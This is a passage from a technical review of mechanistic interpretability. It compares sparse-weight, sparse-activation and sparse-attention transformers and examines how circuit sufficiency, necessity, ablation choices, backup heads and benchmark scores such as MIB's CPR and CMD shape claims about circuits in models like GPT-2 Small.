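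To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A rule passed if the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, the second recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule reliably passed on text the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Training text | Interpretable nonzero weights |
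|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | General text | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The absolute rates are less meaningful, because they changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even by this lenient standard, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained.

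### The cost in capability

Making the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed shrank the circuits but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the model can then choose from more possible connections while each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. Training for longer also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

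The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. This is partly because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An H100 is about 16 times slower at other arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best dense ones. They also couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

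Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used the same training rule on a transformer with about 416 million parameters. They set only 25% to 90% of the weights to zero and trained the model on one narrow task, predicting the next step of short logical proofs, so their work doesn't overcome the limit.

### Bridges to a dense model

If sparse models can't replace dense ones, they may still help to explain them. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. In addition to the usual loss for predicting text, training has three terms:

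- The encoders and decoders should predict each model's activations from the other's.
- If the computation starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Experimenters can then use a channel from a sparse circuit to change the dense model's behaviour. The change to the dense model's activations is

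Δh = α · (a′ − a) · w,

where a is the channel's value on the current prompt, a′ its value on a contrasting prompt, w the row of the bridge that belongs to the channel, and α a strength between 0 and 1.

Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then shifted its activations as if the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type had its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they shifted the activations after "return True" towards those for "while True", which should be followed by a colon, and the probability of a colon rose less steeply.

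These experiments show that the dense model uses information along the direction the bridge provides. They don't show that the dense model computes this information in the same way as the sparse circuit, because the experimenters changed only the result of the computation. Two hand-picked channels are also a small sample. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and hope that bridged models will help researchers study superposition and interference weights. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes interference weights as feature connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

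When Sheng and Fu compared circuits from their independently trained dense and 75% sparse models by groups of connections, the overlap was low and sometimes close to that of a random baseline. Sparsity may not be the cause, since two dense models trained from different starting points could also have different circuits.

### Sparse activations in the MLP blocks

The other designs leave the weights dense and limit the activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 with the largest activations at each token pass on their output. A dense model reached the same loss with MLP blocks one eighth as wide.

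The sparse model's neurons were much easier to describe than those of a dense model. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for the dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with equally wide blocks. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the limit on activations rather than the extra width.

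To find a circuit, Korznikov and colleagues rank neurons by their effect on the probability of the model's next word, and add them one by one with a search that keeps several candidates open. They evaluate the result with two ratios:

F = P_circuit / P_full,

C = P_ablated / P_full.

P_full is the probability that the intact model gives the word. P_circuit is the probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and P_ablated is the probability with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. F, called faithfulness, measures sufficiency and should be close to 1. C, called completeness, measures necessity and should be close to 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower value is better.

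Across 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach 95% of the full model's probability, with a range of 3 to 49. For one prompt, even 50 neurons weren't enough. These circuits are small partly because each accounts for only one word after one prompt, while those of Gao and colleagues account for a whole task. They also contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads remain in place.

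Removing the circuit had very different effects on different prompts:

| Prompt | Next word | Full model's probability | Neurons needed for F ≥ 0.95 | Probability left after ablating them (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baby dropped her toy and started to | cry | 83.8% | 15 | 0.9% |
| Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to | eat | 98.3% | 11 | 19.8% |
| She opened the book and started to | read | 88.8% | 10 | 59.6% |
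| She brushed her hair and looked in the | mirror | 99.9% | 3 | 90.5% |

For "read" and "mirror", C stayed above 0.2 even with 50 neurons in the circuit. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways that support the same word. That is plausible for "read", but the result for "mirror" is due in large part to scoring with probabilities. The probability of "mirror" fell only from 99.9% to about 90%, but its odds fell roughly a hundredfold, from about 1,000 to 1 to about 9 to 1. The odds fell only about sevenfold for "read" and about 240-fold for "eat", so a logit-based score would have made "mirror" look much more like "eat".

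As a control, Korznikov and colleagues ablated 11 random neurons on the "eat" prompt, which left the probability almost unchanged. This is a weak control because a random set of 11 would usually contain no active neurons. Only 8 of a block's 8,192 neurons are active at each token, so a short prompt activates about 1% of them at most.

### Sparse attention added after training

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the attention of already trained models sparse. This too is sparsity of activations, because attention weights, despite their name, are not parameters. Each head computes them anew for every input.

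Their method puts a gate on every attention edge, meaning one token attending to another within one head. The gate is open with probability σ(q·k), where q and k are the query and key, and a closed gate lets nothing through. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the text-prediction loss below a target. As long as the model meets the target, the penalty on open gates grows.

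| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

This reduces capability far less than sparse weights do, and it works on a much larger model. Training took about two weeks for each model, on one GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo.

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads or edges by their patching effects and kept as few as they needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, including versions of the Mary-and-John task, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. On a task where GPT-2 continues a repeated string of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9.

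The one exception was the task where GPT-2 completes a year with a later one, for which the sparse model needed more heads than the original when Draye and colleagues used one ranking for all prompts. They suggest that the sparse model uses different circuits for different prompts of the same task. If so, the circuit for each prompt can be small even when the task as a whole involves a larger collection of circuits. The circuits also come from the retrained model, which may reach its predictions in a different way from the original, even though the predictions are close.

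### When interpretability and sparsity came apart

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) limited activations only during training. They trained a model with about three million parameters on children's stories, using gates that let only the k most relevant neurons and attention units in each layer pass on their output. The loss added the model's error with the gates to its error without them. After training, they removed the gates, leaving an ordinary dense transformer.

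Ferrao and colleagues then ran ACDC on the Mary-and-John task with the same threshold for every model. The circuit had 79 edges in a model trained normally and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablating ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97. They measured sparsity with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values. It also rose, from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76, which is surprising because a higher norm indicates less sparsity. They conclude that specialised components matter more for interpretability than overall sparsity.

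The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Ferrao and colleagues describe the L1 norm as a norm of the activations in one place and of the weights in another, so it isn't clear which of the two became less sparse. The L1 norm also depends on the size of the values, so doubling every weight doubles the norm even though the number of nonzero weights stays the same. The circuit sizes are hard to compare because a fixed ACDC threshold doesn't guarantee that the circuits match their models equally closely. The circuits also didn't shrink steadily as the limit on active units became tighter. With gates that worked layer by layer, allowing 8, 4, 2 and 1 active units gave circuits of 36, 30, 54 and 36 edges.

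## Testing whether the circuit alone is sufficient for the score

Circuit sizes mean little without a measure of how well each circuit reproduces its model. The sufficiency test provides one. It works for any circuit, whether it came from patching, a learned mask or a sparse model, and it takes three runs over the same prompts:

1. Run the full model M and record the average output score, m(M).
2. Keep the circuit C, ablate its complement, let the circuit's components recompute from whatever now reaches them, and record the average score, m(C).
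3. Ablate everything, including the circuit, and record the average score of this empty circuit, m(∅).

The faithfulness score is then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.2 for the circuit. Then f = (3.2 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.90. The value of f is 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty one and 1 if it matches the full model. Arora and colleagues used this formula, with mean ablation, to evaluate their neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

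Wang and colleagues used the simpler ratio m(C)/m(M), which came to 87% for their 26 heads. In the example above, this ratio is 0.91, which is close to f. But if the empty circuit scored 3.0, the ratio would still be 0.91 while f would fall to 0.40, because most of the score would come from the replacement values. Even an empty circuit can reproduce some of the model's predictions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and set every neuron and attention channel at the last token to zero. The model still chose the same next token for 12% of the predictions tested, because the embedding of the current token was enough.

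The recomputation in step 2 is essential. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a variant that runs the model on a corrupted prompt and pastes in the circuit's saved outputs from the clean run. Those outputs come from the intact model, so they can contain information that reached the circuit through components outside it. A circuit could therefore pass this variant without being able to compute those outputs itself.

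Faithfulness can also exceed 1. The complement may contain components that lower the model's score, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 Small, and ablating them raises it. If the circuit in the example scored 4.1, f would be 1.2. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports a 2024 result of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, a small language model, on sentences that are ambiguous at first. For explaining the model's output, a value this high is no better than one well below 1, because the circuit leaves out the components that lower the full model's score.

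### What to put in place of the complement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage that replacing a component's output can do into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the current prompt, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, after which later components may respond as they would to a different prompt, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The usual replacement values differ mainly in how much spoofing they cause.

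| Replacement | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Later components may depend on the usual level of the signal |
| Mean | Whatever is constant across the reference texts | The average may not resemble any real output |
| Resampled | Whatever the two inputs have in common | Details of the other input may conflict with the current one |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the output least | Someone has to fit the constant to the task |

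Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's proposal. For a component with replacement value a, they choose

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) its output with the component fixed at a, and L a loss such as KL divergence. They start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes average loss, so its loss is never higher than that of zero or mean ablation. It also does at least as well as resampling values from random prompts, because the expected loss from resampling is an average over constants that each do no better than the optimal one. None of these replacement values contains information about the current prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any additional loss beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

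By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage. Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small separately on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as random resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. But it did 89% as much damage as resampling from a paired prompt with different names. The paired prompt keeps the rest of the sentence the same, so the replacement values fit in with the rest of the computation. The replacement still depends on the current prompt, however, so it can reveal information about that prompt.

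The replacement value also affects how well a known circuit scores. Under mean ablation and both kinds of resampling, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made Mary-and-John circuit and 84% to 85% lower KL divergence from the full model. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since the hand-made circuit came from a detailed study of the model and should contain most of the important components.

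This argument is reasonable, but optimal ablation gives the circuit some help. A constant can't encode which name is correct, but it can encode whatever all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. It may also be a value that the component never produces. The test therefore shows that the circuit works with the most favourable fixed background, which is a weaker result than showing that it works with the background the model normally supplies.

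### How far the score of one circuit moves

Miller and colleagues kept the Mary-and-John circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, replacing their activations with means and treating each token position separately, and got a score of 87%. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used values resampled from individual prompts instead of means, and also when they ablated the complement at every token position, ignoring the positions specified in the circuit. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the median score well above 100%, even though Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of edges. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

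The result also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 1,000%, is 538%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with ratios in the tens of thousands of percent. More importantly, the ratios for ordinary prompts also varied widely, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel out.

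This sensitivity arises partly because different replacements change the task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries the position of each token to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information and the circuit doesn't need the edge. It does need the edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information. ACDC did badly with resampling on such models because Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit appropriate to resampling, ACDC recovered it perfectly. Similarly, under zero ablation a Mary-and-John circuit needs the components that predict a name, but it doesn't need them under mean ablation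 over similar sentences.

Oskin's measurements show that the problem is much worse for sufficiency than for necessity. Oskin used an attribution method to find a circuit for each of a set of next-token predictions, then tested the same circuits with three replacement values:

| Replacement | Prediction changed after ablating the circuit | Prediction survived with the circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
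| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

The necessity results differ by at most seven percentage points, while the sufficiency results differ by a factor of 11. The number of replaced components probably explains much of this contrast. Ablating a small circuit replaces only a few outputs, and the score loses their large contributions regardless of the replacement values. Keeping only the circuit replaces nearly all the outputs, so replacement values make up most of the circuit's input.

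Oskin argues that zero ablation makes the circuit look better than it is. In this model, the contributions against the predicted token typically add up to about 20 times the net contribution in its favour. Setting the complement to zero removes these opposing contributions, which can help the predicted token rank first even if the circuit is weak.

Other researchers rank the replacements in the opposite order. Yu and colleagues treat zero ablation as the stricter test, and Makou and colleagues say resampling gives an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone. The rankings probably differ because the prompts do. In tasks like Mary-and-John, the corrupted prompt is almost identical to the clean one, so resampling preserves most of the computation, whereas values from an unrelated text add support for other words. Li and Janson's results fit this explanation. At 1,000 edges, the best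 circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower KL divergence than the best under paired resampling, and 88% lower than the best under random resampling. No replacement value is therefore the strictest in general.

A circuit that fails one version of the test may also be close to one that passes. Oskin searched for sets of components that could produce the prediction with everything else at the last token zeroed. The search added components that supplied missing inputs to those already in the set, then removed any that were unneeded. It succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, excluding those that the empty circuit already got right. The median set had 8 of the model's 46,080 neurons and attention channels. Eight random components never produced the right token, and the eight with the largest direct contributions did so only 7% of the time.

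Because zero ablation is so lenient, Oskin also tried a more natural background, a fixed linear map that predicts what each layer normally adds to the residual stream. A different search procedure found sets with a median of 18 components using this background and 16 using zeros. This is good evidence that small sufficient sets don't depend on zeroing the other components at that position. But the search checks every candidate against the known answer, so it shows that such sets exist, not that the model relies on them. The other token positions also compute normally, and attention can bring in much of their results.

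Comparing a circuit with other sets of components requires enough examples. On 28 predictions, adding the components that feed a circuit seemed to help, with 54% of predictions surviving against 32% for an equally large set chosen by direct contribution. On 150 predictions, the set chosen by direct contribution did better, with 65% surviving against 60%. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. This check is useful but easy to pass, because a few edges chosen at random will rarely form a working path from input to output.

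A circuit that passes the sufficiency test can therefore produce the score, on average over the chosen prompts, when particular values replace everything else. The full model may still rely on a redundant set of components, or reach the same score by a different computation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) includes the replacement rule in its definition of what it evaluates, which is a sensible minimum. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) goes further by reporting results for fixed sets of heads under several interventions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

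### Scoring a curve instead of one circuit

A faithfulness score also depends on how many components the researcher includes. One method may score better at 100 edges and another at 1,000. A larger circuit can score worse than a smaller one if the added components lower the output score. In the study of ambiguous sentences, faithfulness approached 1 as the circuits grew, but not steadily. If faithfulness rises past 1 and later comes back down, it will be perfect at some size on the way up, and a researcher who reports only that size will make the circuit look better than it is.

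The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, scores the whole curve. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe how it works. A method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, or a ranking from which the benchmark builds them. The benchmark replaces the complement with values from a paired prompt and computes f for each circuit from the logit difference. If C_k is the circuit with a fraction k of the edges, the two summary scores are

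CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk,

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, and 0 is best.

Suppose f is 0 for the empty circuit, 0.4 with 10% of the edges, 1.6 with 50% and 1 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines gives a CPR of 1.07, which looks almost perfect if read as average faithfulness. The area between the same lines and 1 gives a CMD of 0.35, because excesses and shortfalls both add to it instead of cancelling out. CMD is the relevant measure for explaining an output score, since CPR can reward a method for leaving out the components that hold the score down.

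Very small circuits have little effect on either measure, because k is on a linear scale. If a method's circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.015, lower than the best scores of 0.02 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. One per cent of that model's edges is about 320, several times more than the 68 edges that ACDC kept on the task of completing a year. A method whose circuits did nothing until they included more than half the edges would have a CMD of about 0.75, and random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75 on the benchmark's language models.

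The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and its tasks include Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. EAP-IG, which led the original comparison, sometimes beat exact patching of single edges. On the Mary-and-John task, exact patching had a CPR of 2.30 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but in Qwen-2.5 0.5B EAP-IG was ahead, with 1.63 to 1.21. Exact patching measures each edge with all the others intact, so it doesn't necessarily predict what happens when most of them are removed.

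The results also depend on the replacement value. For GPT-2 Small on the same task, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it ranked edges using paired prompts, 0.29 using means and 0.30 using optimal constants. The benchmark tests circuits with paired prompts, so these results show that a circuit does better when the search and the test use the same replacement. They don't show that paired prompts are the best choice in general.

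Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits to the 2025 shared task, a competition based on MIB. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, got the highest CPR scores by averaging the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. Averaged over three combinations of model and task, CPR rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. The new circuits therefore exceeded the full model's score by more than EAP-IG's circuits did, without matching it any better. This is partly because Mondorf and colleagues tuned the Edge Pruning step to minimise CMD minus CPR.

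Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) reported the strongest CMD scores in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They kept EAP-IG's edge scores but changed how they selected edges. For CMD, EAP-IG ranks edges by absolute value, which can include too many edges that lower the output score. They instead reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and used integer programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total score. On the public test sets, this slightly improved CMD in four of six cases. For GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

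Nikankin and colleagues used integer programming to find circuits with much higher total edge scores than the usual greedy search finds, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. They conclude that the edge scores are inaccurate. As some direct evidence, the scores of 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 Small changed sign between samples of Mary-and-John prompts.

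## Testing whether the circuit is necessary for the score

A circuit that produces the score on its own may still be one that the model can do without. To find out, researchers run the reverse test. They ablate the circuit C, keep its complement, let the complement recompute, and record the average score that remains, m(M∖C). On the same scale as the faithfulness score f, necessity is

n = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

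The necessity n is 0 if the model does just as well without the circuit, and 1 if removing the circuit lowers the logit difference as much as ablating everything. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 2.0 without the circuit and 0.5 with everything ablated, then n = (3.5 − 2.0)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The two formulas also imply that f for a circuit equals 1 − n for its complement, because both come from the same run. The sufficiency test therefore measures how much the model depends on everything outside the circuit, not what happens when the circuit itself is missing.

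### Two toy models

Ablation sets a head's output to zero. In the first toy model, head A gives a score of 4. Head B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 3 if A is ablated. In the second model, the score is the product of the two heads' outputs, which are both 2.

| Toy model | Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | f | Score without the circuit | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | A | 4 | 100% | 3 | 25% |
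| Backup | B | 3 | 75% | 4 | 0% |
| Backup | A and B | 4 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Product | A | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Product | B | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

In the backup model, A is fully sufficient but only 25% necessary. In the product model, each head is necessary and neither is sufficient. In both models, ablating the two heads together lowers the score by 4, but the effects of ablating each head alone add up to 1 in the backup model and 8 in the product model.

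The replacement value matters here too. If ablation in the product model sets a head's output to 1 instead of 0, the empty circuit scores 1 and either head alone scores 2. Each head is then 67% necessary and 33% sufficient, though the model hasn't changed.

### Completeness

Wang and colleagues built both tests into a broader criterion, completeness. A complete circuit keeps behaving like the model when both suffer the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

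|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference. If K is empty, this compares the circuit with the full model, as the sufficiency test does. If K is the whole circuit, it compares an empty circuit with the complement, as the necessity test does. In the backup model, the circuit that contains only A has an incompleteness score of 0 for the empty subset and 3 when K is A.

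The Mary-and-John circuit has 26 heads and about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores. But a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Most of the sets it found mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

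Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the full circuit. But it did badly on the tests using random subsets and whole groups of heads, where the full circuit did well. A researcher who measured only sufficiency would have chosen the simpler circuit. The greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

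### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Ablating the name movers has an effect similar to the one in the first toy model. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspect that the model had learned to work without some of its parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they then held the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the loss, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

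Both toy cases occur among individual heads in this circuit. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched every head in both directions. Restoring name mover 9.9 in a run on the corrupted prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Corrupting it in a run on the clean prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, and eleven other heads had a larger effect. The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads showed the opposite pattern. Restoring any one of them did almost nothing, because its signal is useful only when other heads are also active. But all nine ranked among the 26 most important heads when corrupted in a run on the clean prompt.

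The same study casts doubt on some of the documented backup heads. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Wang and colleagues had picked backup heads that had a large direct effect after the name movers were removed, and a head could meet that criterion without its effect having grown. Head 10.2, however, does compensate, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The largest change that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report was in head 10.7, a negative name mover. This head normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are removed. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from head 10.7 no longer lowering the logit difference.

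Interactions can also push necessity above 100%. In the same experiments, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. By the formula above, the circuit is 129% necessary. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. These figures also give f = 61% instead of the original 87%, because the experiments used a different ablation method.

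### Searching for components that compensate

Methods that score components one at a time in the intact model will give an inactive backup a score near zero. Gong and colleagues' method starts from a list of primary heads supplied by the researcher. It ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. In the toy model, B's effect would grow from 0 to 3.

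With the three name movers as the primary heads, this ranking separated the eight documented backups from all other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. These figures cover only one choice of K, the name movers, and not the subsets a greedy search might find. The evidence is weaker for other mechanisms. The ranking agreed with a separate measurement of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four groups of heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

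Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, removed the need for a list of primary components. Their method searches over sets of heads:

1. Give every head a trainable number, add random noise to each number, and select the k heads with the highest totals.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt with those k heads at their corrupted values. Optionally, pin some later heads to their clean values.
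3. Measure how far the logit difference falls, and adjust the numbers by gradient descent so that sets with large effects become more likely.
4. Repeat, starting with large sets and reducing k in stages. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded along the way.

If a head and its backup are in the same set, the search measures their joint effect. If the backup is outside the set, pinning it prevents it from compensating. The pinned heads are called witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Her throw makes a difference to the outcome only if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. Similarly, ablating the name movers as a group lowered the logit difference by 0.14 without witnesses and by 1.16 with them. Ablating the backups lowered it by 0.74 without witnesses and by 0.60 with them,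 so the name movers had the larger effect only when witnesses were used.

The practical gain was modest. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested three models on five tasks each, and averaged necessity over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. With one configuration per model, their method scored 0.65, compared with 0.64 for patching heads one at a time and ranking them by signed effect, and 0.51 for EAP-IG. Even the 0.01 lead over head patching is doubtful, because they had chosen each configuration by its scores on these tasks. The method has a clearer advantage in speed on large models: on Llama 3.1 8B, the search took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

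Pinning every eligible witness made the circuits worse on GPT-2 Small and Llama, probably in part because the final test lets all the heads outside the circuit compensate. A search that pins the backup heads gains nothing by including them in the circuit, so they can still restore the score in that test. Training on sets of heads instead of single heads improved the results on all three models.

### Random circuits and unrelated tasks

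The usual control for a necessity test is to ablate random sets of the same size, as Lepori and colleagues did for their circuits in GPT-2. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers identified the backups no better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.40. So the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

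Random sets don't reveal whether a circuit belongs to one task or serves many. For that, *Slaying the Hydra* proposes a net score:

net = min(1, n) − average of max(0, n_j) over the other tasks,

where n_j is the damage that ablating the same circuit does to task j. If a circuit is 90% necessary for its own task, and removing it costs two other tasks 50% and 10%, its net score is 0.6. In Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG's circuits were about as necessary as the best on four of five tasks. But three of the five had negative net scores, because the method kept selecting the same heads for different tasks. Ablating those heads harmed the other tasks more than the intended one.

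The result of a deletion test can also depend on which sparse autoencoder the features come from. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to only one word, using autoencoders trained by different groups. For one family, LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so other features could evidently replace the missing one. Features from two other families were much harder to replace. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the autoencoders were trained, so a feature may be redundant because of the autoencoder rather than the model.

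### Hypothesis tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, and researchers had found the other four in trained models. There were three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
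- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the complement's score should have no statistical relation to the full model's score across prompts.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenters had added to it.

They also ran a more lenient test, partial necessity. A circuit passes if, in at least 90% of comparisons, removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. They drew the random circuits first from the part of the model outside the circuit, and then from the whole model.

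| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Beats random circuits from the complement | Beats random circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
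| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

None of the four circuits from trained models passed all three strict tests, and only one passed independence, the strict test of necessity. But all four did better than random circuits drawn from the rest of the model, so researchers had clearly found important parts of these models.

Independence is a strict requirement, because the complement's score can be related to the full model's even if the complement gets every answer wrong. This can happen when the complement favors the wrong name more strongly on some prompts than on others. A circuit could therefore be 100% necessary on average and still fail the test. Passing is also limited evidence of independence, because the test can miss a relation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests do.

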